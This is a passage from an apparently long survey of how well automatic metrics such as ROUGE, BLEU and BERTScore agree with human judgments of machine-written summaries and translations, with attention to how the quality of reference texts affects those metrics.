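| Fine-tuned, then preference-trained | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences of the text | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45% | 40% |

On both datasets, all three of the other systems had higher ROUGE scores than the preference-trained model, but labellers preferred it to two of them by a wide margin. It is less clear that the labellers were right. The model copied 71 percent of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98 percent on news. Labellers liked this so much that they chose its summaries over the human-written references 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 84 percent on news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the references, by an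 even wider margin.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers intended. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and labellers could work fast by only checking whether a sentence appeared in the source. On the Reddit task, labellers chose the same summary out of four as the researchers 46 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time.

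Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for statements that the source did not support. The preference-trained model had 26 accurate summaries on Reddit and 29 on news. The fine-tuned model had 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The labellers' ranking was therefore better than ROUGE's on accuracy, but anyone who wanted a summary in new words would have had reason to distrust both rankings.

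This experience led to changes in the 2020 study. The researchers collected choices in large batches and trained and monitored the labellers, who then agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of summary pairs. The larger preference-trained model copied slightly less than its fine-tuned counterpart. Its word-pair overlap with the source post was 46.0 percent, against 48.9 percent, so copying cannot explain its advantage. The 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model did copy a little more than its counterpart (53.3 percent against 49.0).

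### A case in which both measures improved

Preference training does not always lower ROUGE. In *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022) took a model fine-tuned on summaries of everyday conversations and trained it further on human feedback about 1,000 of them. ROUGE-1 rose from 47.3 to 48.3 and ROUGE-2 from 21.2 to 23.7. On 200 test conversations, people preferred the new model's summaries 82 percent of the time, so ROUGE and human judgment ranked the two models the same way.

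The kind of feedback probably helped raise the ROUGE score. Besides choosing between summaries, annotators highlighted the important phrases in each conversation, and the reward went up when a summary was close in meaning to those phrases. The highlights largely matched the content of the references, so this part of the reward moved the model towards the references. When the reward used only the choices, ROUGE-1 was 47.5, barely above the starting point.

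Even in this favourable case, ROUGE was poor at judging single summaries. It matched human choices 55.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for the learned reward. The two results are compatible because errors on single summaries can cancel out in an average.

### Lost ability or changed style

OpenAI extended preference training from summaries to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. Yet preference training lowered scores on four public datasets: SQuAD, DROP (questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag and a French–English translation test from 2015. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes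 with making a model do what people want.

SQuAD and DROP are normally scored with token F1 and the translation dataset with BLEU, both of which measure word overlap. The fourth dataset, HellaSwag, offers four possible endings to a short passage, and the usual score is the share of passages for which the model gives the right ending the highest probability. The model writes nothing, so it cannot lose points for phrasing an answer differently. The drop on HellaSwag therefore suggests that preference training changed more than answer style.

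Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. They added the term

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

to the training objective, where $x$ is text from the original pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight. This rewards the model for still predicting such text well. Scores improved on all four datasets, with no large change in how often labellers preferred the model. HellaSwag ended above GPT-3, while SQuAD, DROP and translation remained below it.

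The three datasets that did not fully recover are the ones with overlap scores, as would be expected if the remaining loss were partly due to style. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, perhaps because the instructions to labellers favoured expressions of uncertainty. Such answers lose points under token F1. But the same pattern would appear if preference training had damaged reading and translation more than the ability to pick a plausible ending. Ouyang and colleagues treated the drops as lost performance and did not separate the two explanations. Doing so would require checking by hand how many of the low-scoring answers were correct.

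Their study also found that public datasets differed from what customers used the models for, a problem that better scoring would not solve. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of public tasks with written instructions, 78 and 79 percent of the time respectively. One reason, the researchers suggested, is that public datasets tend to cover tasks that are easy to score automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

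### BLEU with strong references

The best evidence for overlap metrics comes from Chang and colleagues, whose BLEU scores agreed with chat users' choices almost as often as a reward model did (74.2 against 76.7 percent). ROUGE agreed with people's choices on the Reddit summaries only about 57 percent of the time, but that figure is not directly comparable with BLEU's. The chat comparisons left out ties and used answers from different models, which can differ widely in quality, whereas the Reddit pairs came from a single model and were harder to tell apart.

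It is fairer to compare each metric with a reward model on the same pairs. BLEU scored 24.2 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, about 90 percent of the reward model's 26.7-point gain. On the 6.7-billion fine-tuned model's summaries, ROUGE scored 6.9 points above guessing, about 35 percent of the reward model's 19.7-point gain. Much of the difference between BLEU and ROUGE therefore remains after allowing for the difficulty of the pairs.

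The quality of the references probably explains much of this difference. The references for the chat answers came from some of the strongest language models of early 2025. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave agreement above 72 percent, and using five references added only about two points. With one reference from a very small model, BLEU's gain was only about 40 percent of the reward model's, close to ROUGE's share on Reddit. The Reddit references were casual summaries by the posters, and people preferred the better models' summaries to them.

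Style may matter as well. The chat answers and their references all came from assistant-type models with similar habits of layout and explanation, so a mismatch in style would have lowered one answer's score little more than the other's. Agreement fell when the references were unlike the answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, wrote references 4.5 times as long as the answers, BLEU agreed with users 69.5 percent of the time. On a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU's performance also varied by subject. It came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did badly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct expressions can look quite different. None of these tests ranked whole systems by their average BLEU, so they do not rule out that BLEU could reverse the order of models trained in different ways.

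Chang and colleagues also trained models with BLEU as the reward. They had the model write eight answers to each prompt, scored each answer with BLEU against a single reference, and trained the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely. They used the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU, from a pool where people had written 45 percent of the references. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a reward model's scores. They also fine-tuned on the references, once with a single pass over the data and once with as many training steps as reinforcement learning took. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks graded by an LLM judge.

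| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuned, one pass | Fine-tuned, equal steps | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU worked for all three models and did nearly as well as training with the reward model, although it was clearly behind on the smallest. Fine-tuning for the same number of steps did about as well or better, so the experiment does not show that overlap is the best way to use a reference. In a small human check, two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model trained in each way. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better than or tied with the other in 67.5 and 52.5 percent of cases.

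This success seems to contradict the failure of selection by ROUGE on Reddit. One likely reason for the difference is that the Reddit model had less left to learn from its references. It had already been fine-tuned on them, while Chang and colleagues chose prompts on which their models' answers overlapped little with the references. After training on 1,000 such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an average of 45.3. With 1,000 prompts on which its BLEU was already high, it reached 33.4, slightly less than before training. The Llama model, which the researchers had fine-tuned beforehand on the whole pool of 50,000 prompts, gained the least from the BLEU reward. The result also depended heavily on which model wrote the references. On the low-BLEU prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4 with references from Claude and 34.6 with the long references from Gemini, which was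 almost the same as before training.

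## GPT-3 against fine-tuned news summarisers

Preference-trained models trailed fine-tuned ones only slightly on ROUGE for the Reddit posts, but the gap was much wider for news. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with models that other researchers had fine-tuned on news summaries. Readers chose GPT-3's summaries most often, but those summaries had the lowest ROUGE-L scores, 7 points below the best model's on one dataset and 20 points below on another.

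### Three systems and their styles

BRIO, the fine-tuned system, had state-of-the-art results at the time. One version was trained on CNN/DM, where the references are bullet points that accompany CNN and Daily Mail articles. Another was trained on XSum, where the reference is the first sentence of a BBC article and the input is the rest. Both sets of references have flaws. The second system, T0, was trained on many tasks using written instructions, and its training data included both datasets.

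The third system, text-davinci-002, was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI did not disclose its exact training data. An earlier version was trained on prompts from customers and labellers, which included summarisation tasks but, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, nothing from either news dataset. To match the length of the references, they asked GPT-3 for three sentences on each CNN article and one on each BBC article, and its summaries had the requested number of sentences 98 percent of the time.

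BRIO's style depended on its training data. In its summaries of CNN articles, 36 percent of the word pairs did not appear in the article, compared with 61 percent for BBC articles. For GPT-3 the figures were 41 and 42 percent. When summarising a CNN article about mortgages, BRIO copied the average interest rate of 5.09 percent and the week it applied to. GPT-3 wrote that rates had fallen slightly but were still well above last year's, and added that the US central bank was raising interest rates to control inflation.

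### What readers chose

The standard test articles might have been in GPT-3's training data, so Goyal and colleagues collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022. For each article, three crowd workers read the summaries from all three systems, picked one or more as best and one or more as worst, and explained their choices. US residents judged the CNN summaries and UK residents the BBC ones. The researchers asked workers to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web, without defining a good summary.

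The table shows how often each system won the majority vote for best or worst, next to its average ROUGE-L score on 500 older test articles from each dataset.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% | 28.5 | 35.8 |

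GPT-3's lead was statistically significant on both news sources. Workers complained that T0's CNN summaries were short and included irrelevant details, such as long quotations, while missing key points. When they marked a BRIO summary of a BBC article as the worst, they mainly cited misleading or incorrect information.

Three systems and two news sources give six pairs to rank. ROUGE-L ranked five of them in the wrong order, giving a Kendall's tau of −1/3 on CNN and −1 on the BBC. The only pair it ranked correctly, BRIO above T0 on CNN, had the smallest gap in ROUGE-L, at 3.0 points. But researchers, relying on work such as that of Deutsch and colleagues, had regarded differences of about five points or more as the reliable ones.

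### Metrics that compare meaning

One possible explanation is that ROUGE gives no credit for synonyms. BERTScore avoids this problem by representing each word as a vector that depends on its context, so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. If $e_w$ is the vector of word $w$, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{w \in o}\max_{v \in r}\cos(e_w, e_v), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{v \in r}\max_{w \in o}\cos(e_w, e_v),$$

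and the score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. MoverScore also works with such vectors and measures how far one text's vectors would have to move to match the other's. QAEval generates questions from the reference and tests whether a question-answering model can answer them from the output.

All three scored GPT-3 below BRIO on CNN, Daily Mail and XSum articles. On XSum, BERTScore was 0.869 for GPT-3 and 0.901 for BRIO, and QAEval's F1 was 0.119 against 0.224. On CNN, the BERTScore gap was very small (0.858 against 0.864), but the QAEval gap was still clear (0.159 against 0.211).

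These results suggest that a summary covering different points from the reference will score low even if the metric allows for synonyms. QAEval's scores may reflect a real difference in content, since GPT-3's CNN summaries had fewer names, dates and figures than BRIO's (10.5 per 100 words against 12.9), but readers preferred GPT-3's summaries anyway. QAEval also relies partly on word matching, because it grades answers by exact match and token F1.

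### The dataset T0 had not seen

T0 allows a more direct test of whether familiarity with the reference summaries raises a model's score, because its training data included CNN/DM and XSum but not Newsroom, another collection of news summaries. The table gives ROUGE-L for T0, GPT-3 and PEGASUS, an older model fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Dataset | In T0's training data | PEGASUS | T0 | GPT-3 | T0 minus GPT-3 |
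|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | yes | 28.2 | 28.5 | 24.7 | +3.8 |
| Daily Mail | yes | 36.7 | 34.0 | 28.1 | +5.9 |
| XSum | yes | 39.6 | 35.8 | 20.6 | +15.2 |
| Newsroom | no | 35.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 | −0.8 |

This amounts to a natural experiment. The same two models appear in every row, but T0 was trained on summaries from the first three datasets and not from Newsroom. If T0 scored higher on those three because it was a better news summariser in general, it should also have led on Newsroom. But GPT-3 was slightly ahead there on every reference-based metric, including BERTScore, MoverScore and QAEval.

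The evidence is limited, because Newsroom is the only dataset outside T0's training data, it also differs from the others in other ways, and nobody rated the summaries of its articles. Training on a dataset could also teach a model something useful, such as which facts editors put first. On CNN, however, readers compared T0 with GPT-3 and most often picked T0 as the worst, although it had the higher ROUGE score. T0's ROUGE advantage there therefore probably came from matching the references' style.

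General-purpose models do not always lose on ROUGE. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores on the news dataset XL-Sum, while several small fine-tuned models scored much lower. This would fit the Newsroom result if the small models were trained on other datasets.

### Metrics that use no reference

If the references are the problem, a metric could compare the summary with the article instead. Goyal and colleagues tried seven such metrics. SUPERT compares a summary with the article sentences it identifies as important, and BLANC measures how much the summary helps a model with a language-understanding task. The other five estimate whether the article supports the summary. QuestEval and QAFactEval do this with questions and answers, while FactCC, DAE and SummaC use models that judge whether one text follows from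 another.

On CNN, all seven metrics ranked GPT-3, BRIO and T0 in a different order from human readers, and only FactCC put GPT-3 first. On XSum, six of the seven matched the human order. However, Goyal and colleagues noticed that these metrics tended to give lower scores to systems that used more new wording. GPT-3 used less new wording than the other two on XSum's BBC articles, so this bias would have favoured the system that readers preferred.

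Goyal and colleagues gave two reasons for the failures. The developers of FactCC and DAE trained them with reference summaries as examples of correct ones, so these metrics still reward the references' style. The developers of other metrics, such as QuestEval and QAFactEval, tested them only on the older benchmarks and on fine-tuned models, and chose their components to catch the errors such models make. Most of the metrics that check facts gave GPT-3 low scores on CNN, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries. Their reading was informal, though, and they did not publish a count of errors by system.

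### How well the comparison holds up

The human ratings and the ROUGE scores come from different articles. This probably matters little for CNN, where Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in quality between GPT-3's summaries of older and newer articles. It matters more for the BBC, because XSum's inputs lack the first sentence, while the workers judged summaries of complete articles. The complete articles caused BRIO to produce very poor output about 30 percent of the time. The researchers replaced these summaries with another of BRIO's candidates or ran the model again without the first sentence, which improved the output but often introduced factual errors.

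The missing sentence may also have lowered GPT-3's ROUGE score on XSum, because that sentence is the reference summary and can contain facts found nowhere else in the article. The 20-point gap on XSum therefore probably overstates ROUGE's error on the systems in the human study. The CNN result is better evidence, even though the gap there is smaller.

Length is another possible explanation, since GPT-3's CNN summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues reported that the difference in length between GPT-3's summary and the runner-up's had a correlation with the difference in votes of 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC, so readers did not favour GPT-3 much more when its summary was much longer. But the correlation could also be low if readers always chose the longer text, whether it was longer by two words or twenty. Stiennon and colleagues had estimated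 the preference between summaries of equal length for the Reddit posts, but Goyal and colleagues did not do so for the news articles.

Workers often disagreed with one another. All three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30 percent of articles, and at least one chose the runner-up for more than 60 percent. A metric could therefore fail to match many workers' choices on single articles and still rank the systems correctly. Agreement was higher in a second experiment, in which workers judged summaries that had to focus on a particular person or organisation. A majority preferred GPT-3 to a fine-tuned model for about 70 percent of these requests, and more than half of the votes were unanimous. The more specific task may have made it easier to agree on what a good summary was.

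The ranking might also have changed if the instructions had defined quality. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) gives an extreme example, although the judge was a language model. The judge compared two models' summaries of 200 hospital stays. One question was about omitted facts that the evidence supported, and another was about added facts that it supported. The judge had a clear preference on both questions for 135 stays, and in 102 of these it preferred a different model on each question.

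People can also prefer different summaries for different qualities. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to compare human-written references with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts ranged from Chinese fiction to EU law. Workers rated the references higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. In the overall ranking, the references beat each model in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons. The study included no fine-tuned summarisers, so it cannot show whether ROUGE would misrank them. It does suggest that readers asked only to pick a summary may give more weight to fluency than to content. If Goyal and colleagues had asked which summary was most informative, BRIO's extra names and figures might have counted for more.

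GPT-3 was also larger than its competitors, and OpenAI may have trained it on human preferences between summaries. The study therefore cannot show that instruction tuning produces better summaries than fine-tuning. This matters less for the conclusion about metrics, because a good metric should have ranked GPT-3's summaries higher whatever made readers prefer them.

### Comparisons with newer models

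Later studies have repeated parts of this comparison. In *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025*, Agustoslu (2025) describes an entry in a contest to summarise answers to health questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the contest's data, wrote all the summaries. In one variant, a larger Llama model first picked out causes, suggestions and other important points for the smaller model to summarise. With this step, ROUGE-L fell from 22.9 to 19.4 and BERTScore from 0.645 to 0.535, while the average of two factual-accuracy metrics rose from 0.282 to 0.302.

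The gain in accuracy is small, and the test set had only 50 items, which Agustoslu also used to compare the approaches. One of the two accuracy metrics was SummaC, which had failed to rank the systems correctly on CNN. A drop in ROUGE does not by itself show better factual accuracy, since ROUGE-L fell to 20.4 and average accuracy also fell slightly when the small model picked out the points.

In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training objective more cleanly. They trained Qwen3 models to summarise everyday chats, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version for high ROUGE and BERTScore results and a length close to the reference summary's. They rewarded the other for all of these and for covering the key information, understanding what speakers implied, staying faithful to the chat and being concise.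 The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering.

| Measure | Without the quality reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 47.6 | 46.4 |
| BERTScore | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Share of claims supported by the chat | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Score from a model of human preferences | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The pattern was the same when the models answered without reasoning. ROUGE fell only slightly, probably because both versions were still rewarded for it. No people rated the summaries. Instead, one model checked the claims and another predicted preferences. The extra reward targeted similar qualities, so part of the gain may come from training towards what the evaluators measure.

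Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, found a similar split in medical dialogue. They fine-tuned the older Llama-2 model on 5,000 doctor-patient conversations that ChatGPT had written. Scores on BLEU, ROUGE and a third overlap metric, METEOR, all improved, but GPT-4 as a judge slightly preferred the original model. The study had no human raters.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (Goldsack, Scarton and Lin, 2025) tested two prompts for writing plain-language summaries of biomedical articles, changing only the prompt given to each model. One prompt asked for a summary for non-experts. The other had the model first answer questions about the article's background, findings and importance. Four people without training in biomedicine compared 20 pairs of summaries from each model.

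For the two largest models, Llama 3 and DBRX, the judges preferred the two-step prompt in 65 percent (13 of 20) and 70 percent (14 of 20) of pairs, although it lowered ROUGE-L by 1.1 and 0.5 points. With so few pairs, chance could easily produce these preferences. The clearest result was for the smallest model, Phi-2, where the judges agreed with ROUGE-L. The two-step prompt cut ROUGE-L from 39.4 to 32.5, and the judges preferred the simple prompt in 80 percent of pairs.

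Newer general-purpose models can still trail small models on ROUGE. *SCURank* (2026) compared GPT-4o with small distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones, on news articles with newly written human references. GPT-4o scored 26.0 on ROUGE-L, against 30.1 for one of the small models. The two were nearly equal on BERTScore (69.4 and 69.5), and GPT-4o scored higher on BLEURT, a learned metric (54.7 against 52.2). Without human ratings of the same summaries, we can't tell which metric ranks the models correctly.

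Broader tests of metrics are consistent with the 2022 study. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries, from short news reports to long legal and scientific texts. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or negatively with the ratings, and LLM judges did substantially better. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) likewise found that an LLM-based method generally agreed with human scores much better than ROUGE and BERTScore did. This comparison used scores for individual summaries, not averages for whole systems.

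*Simplify-This* (2026) found the opposite pattern in text simplification, where a model rewrites a sentence in easier language. Raters preferred the output of fine-tuned models in 46.9 percent of comparisons and that of prompted models in 31.5 percent, and called the rest equal. Scores on SARI, an overlap metric that uses both the original sentence and the references, were also higher for fine-tuning. BART-base scored 36.1 after fine-tuning and 26.9 with the prompt that gave the best SARI score. Its scores on BERTScore and the learned metric LENS were higher with prompting, but 70 percent of the prompted outputs were identical to the original sentence, as were 93 percent with the prompt that gave the best LENS score.

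## Poor reference summaries and what better ones change

ROUGE-L gave GPT-3's news summaries the lowest scores, although readers liked them best. The metric could be the cause, but so could the references, because a good summary won't necessarily resemble a poor reference. Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by keeping the metric and changing the references.

### Facts that the article does not contain

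XSum's references are the openings of BBC articles, so they can contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), three annotators marked every part of a summary that the article did not support. In 76.9 percent of 500 references, all three agreed on at least one unsupported word. Most of these references added outside information, which was presumably true. One article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London does not give the year of the election, but its reference includes "2016".

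When a reference summary includes details that aren't in the article, a model that keeps to the article can match them only through general knowledge or luck. A model trained on such references learns to add similar details, often without the information to get them right. In summaries from the four XSum-trained systems that Maynez and colleagues rated, more than 90 percent of the added information was false.

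The researchers also used a separate model to choose, for each article, the one of the four systems' summaries it judged most likely to follow from the article. The share of fully supported summaries rose from 26.9 percent for the best single system to 31.5 percent, while ROUGE-L fell from 31.3 to 28.9. Part of that fall occurred because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores.

### People rate the references

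Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate summaries from 18 systems and rate the references as if they came from one more system. They used 100 articles from each of CNN/DM and XSum. Two of the systems were the fine-tuned models BRIO and PEGASUS. The other 16 were combinations of model and prompt, using ten language models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. All ten wrote summaries after seeing five example articles with their references, and six, all from OpenAI, also wrote summaries from an instruction alone.

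Three crowd workers rated each summary. They judged whether it was faithful (supported by the article) and scored its coherence and relevance (whether it picks out the important content) from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings for some of the systems. Instruct Davinci is the largest instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

| Rating | Instruct Davinci, instruction only | Instruct Davinci, five examples | BRIO | PEGASUS | References |
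|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM: faithful | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| CNN/DM: coherent | 4.15 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 3.93 | 3.20 |
| CNN/DM: relevant | 4.60 | 4.49 | 4.40 | 4.38 | 3.94 |
| XSum: faithful | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| XSum: coherent | 4.41 | 4.83 | 4.68 | 4.73 | 4.13 |
| XSum: relevant | 4.28 | 4.33 | 3.89 | 3.85 | 3.00 |

The reference summaries did worse than most of the models. On XSum, only the smallest GPT-3 model had a lower faithfulness score than the references' 0.37. On CNN/DM, the references were weakest on coherence, probably because they began as separate bullet points.

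Adding five XSum references to the prompt lowered Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77, while its coherence rose. BRIO and PEGASUS, which were trained on the whole dataset, scored even lower on faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues therefore thought that fine-tuned models might do much better with better training data, and they left open which training method is best for summaries.

### ROUGE-L with the original references

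The researchers next computed Kendall's tau between each metric's average scores and the human ratings. For ROUGE-L, tau depended heavily on the quality being rated. The table shows each tau next to the references' human rating for the same quality.

| Quality | Rating of the references | Tau for ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, XSum | 0.37 out of 1 | −0.27 |
| Faithfulness, CNN/DM | 0.84 out of 1 | 0.54 |
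| Relevance, XSum | 3.00 out of 5 | 0.30 |
| Coherence, CNN/DM | 3.20 out of 5 | 0.48 |
| Relevance, CNN/DM | 3.94 out of 5 | 0.72 |
| Coherence, XSum | 4.13 out of 5 | 0.71 |

ROUGE-L agreed with people best on the qualities that the references had. Six values from two datasets are limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense, since similarity to an unfaithful reference doesn't show that a summary is faithful. Word matching cannot be the main cause of the negative tau on XSum, because BERTScore, which compares meanings, also had a negative tau (−0.23), as did the learned metric BLEURT (−0.08). QAFactEval, which checks a summary against the article and uses no reference, reached 0.55.

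The tau of 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DM hides a mistake in how ROUGE-L ranks models trained in different ways. ROUGE-L scored the two fine-tuned models, BRIO and PEGASUS, above the language models, although people rated five of the language-model combinations as more relevant than either. This mistake barely affects tau. If ROUGE-L had put both fine-tuned models above all 16 language-model combinations and made no other mistake, only 10 of the 153 pairs would be in the wrong order, and tau would be 0.87.

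Among the language models alone, a ROUGE-L difference of more than 0.05 (5 points on the 100-point scale) usually went with a better human rating. A researcher could therefore have used ROUGE-L on CNN/DM to choose between two language models, but not to decide whether either was better than BRIO. The mistake was small in terms of quality, since Instruct Davinci's relevance rating was only 0.2 points above BRIO's.

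### New references from freelance writers

To test whether better references would help, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in around 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Three writers summarised each article. For XSum, the writers worked from the complete articles, including the opening that the dataset uses as its reference. Crowd workers rated 100 of the new summaries, which averaged 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 0.64, 3.59 and 3.45 for the original references across the two datasets.

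With the new summaries as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. The metric was the same, so the old references caused at least much of the failure.

The test was small, though, covering one metric, one quality and 50 articles. The researchers showed the new correlation in a graph without giving its value. They also didn't report whether the new references would have corrected ROUGE-L's preference for fine-tuned models on CNN/DM. The new references were longer, which may have contributed to the change.

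One of their examples suggests that a new reference could reduce such errors without removing them. The article is about a £140,000 handbag. The dataset's reference begins "Rare tote is so exclusive" and names the brand, Hermes, only in its last word. GPT-3 without instruction tuning wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world and ended with an irrelevant question. It also copied two long phrases that appear in the reference. Instruct Davinci correctly described the bag, its price and its value as an investment, in its own words. These are the ROUGE-L F1 scores, calculated from the published texts by counting whole words:

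| Summary | Dataset's reference | Freelance writer's reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The writer's version cuts GPT-3's lead from 0.28 to 0.03, but the worse summary still ranks first, partly because the writer also used the phrase "an extremely good investment".

### References no better than the output

The freelance writers' summaries were much better than the old references but no better than Instruct Davinci's. Six annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries of nearly equal length, one by a writer and one by the model, and overall they liked both equally. They agreed little with each other about which summary they preferred overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.32 when they judged which summary contained more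 facts.

Instruct Davinci copied an average of 12.1 words at a time from the article, compared with 2.1 for the writers. Each annotator fairly consistently preferred one of these two styles. One annotator, who had also worked as a writer and paraphrased heavily, still chose the model's summaries 57 percent of the time.

A summary closer to the reference is probably better when the reference is clearly better than every system's summary, but when a system's summary is as good as the reference, the distance between them mostly reflects style. Zhang and colleagues warned against treating even well-paid writers' summaries as the ground truth.

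Human references in translation have similar problems. In a large annual translation contest, expert annotators mark errors in the human references as well as in the systems' output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Between 19 and 87 percent of the reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the pair and year.

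### Paraphrased references in translation

Accurate references can also favour one training method. Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the original, a style called translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that BLEU rewards systems that write the same way. They asked linguists to reword the German references from a 2019 English–German contest as much as possible without changing the meaning.

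They then compared three systems. The first was trained only on pairs of English and German sentences. The second also used back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary German text into English to create more pairs. The third used automatic post-editing, in which another model makes the output sound more natural.

| Measure | Sentence pairs only | Back-translation | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
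| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 37.9 | 34.6 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.9 | 12.7 |

With the standard reference, BLEU gave its highest score to the system that people rated lowest, but with the paraphrased reference it ranked all three systems as people did. The margins in that correct ranking are only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the paraphrases mainly removed a false lead of up to 4.8 points and added only a weak signal.

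The paraphrases also helped BLEU rank the contest entries. Among the seven entries that people rated highest, BLEU put 8 of the 21 pairs in the wrong order with the standard reference and none with the paraphrased one, although two pairs tied. Tau over all 22 entries rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the previous year's contest from 0.75 to 0.91.

The paraphrases were the best references, even though people rated them less accurate than the originals, at 81.8 out of 100 compared with 85.3. Freitag and colleagues suspected that restructured sentences are harder to rate. The paraphrases seem to have helped by changing which words counted. The winning system's most frequent four-token matches were stock phrases with the standard references, such as the German for "he said", but more specific phrases with the paraphrased ones, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

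Matching names is useful only if the reference has them right. Kim and colleagues replaced names in references with other names and ranked nine translation systems again. Under chrF, an overlap metric that compares sequences of characters, 6 to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order, depending on the language, compared with 1 to 3 under the learned metrics XCOMET and MetricX. The test overstates the problem for ordinary references, where errors in names made up between 2.6 and 14.7 percent of the marked errors in the three datasets that recorded them separately.

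Restructuring does not always make a reference more useful. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared four Czech translations of the same English news texts, ranging from ordinary commercial work to versions by academic translation specialists. Agreement between metric scores and human ratings was measured on single segments and averaged over six metrics. The poorest translations gave the lowest tau (0.129), but those from a good commercial agency gave a higher tau (0.154) than the specialists' versions (0.147). The specialists had often rearranged sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made their wording harder for a system to match.

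The two results may differ because Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, where each system's consistent tendencies matter more than chance in single sentences. Zouhar and Bojar expected the specialists' translations to become more useful as systems produce more natural text. If they are right, the best style of reference depends on the systems being compared.

### The choice among several good references

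Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, tested how much a ranking depends on who wrote the references. One of their datasets had 100 CNN/DM articles, each with its original reference and ten newer ones by crowd workers. They picked one reference at random for each article, ranked 20 summarisation systems with those references, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated tau between the rankings.

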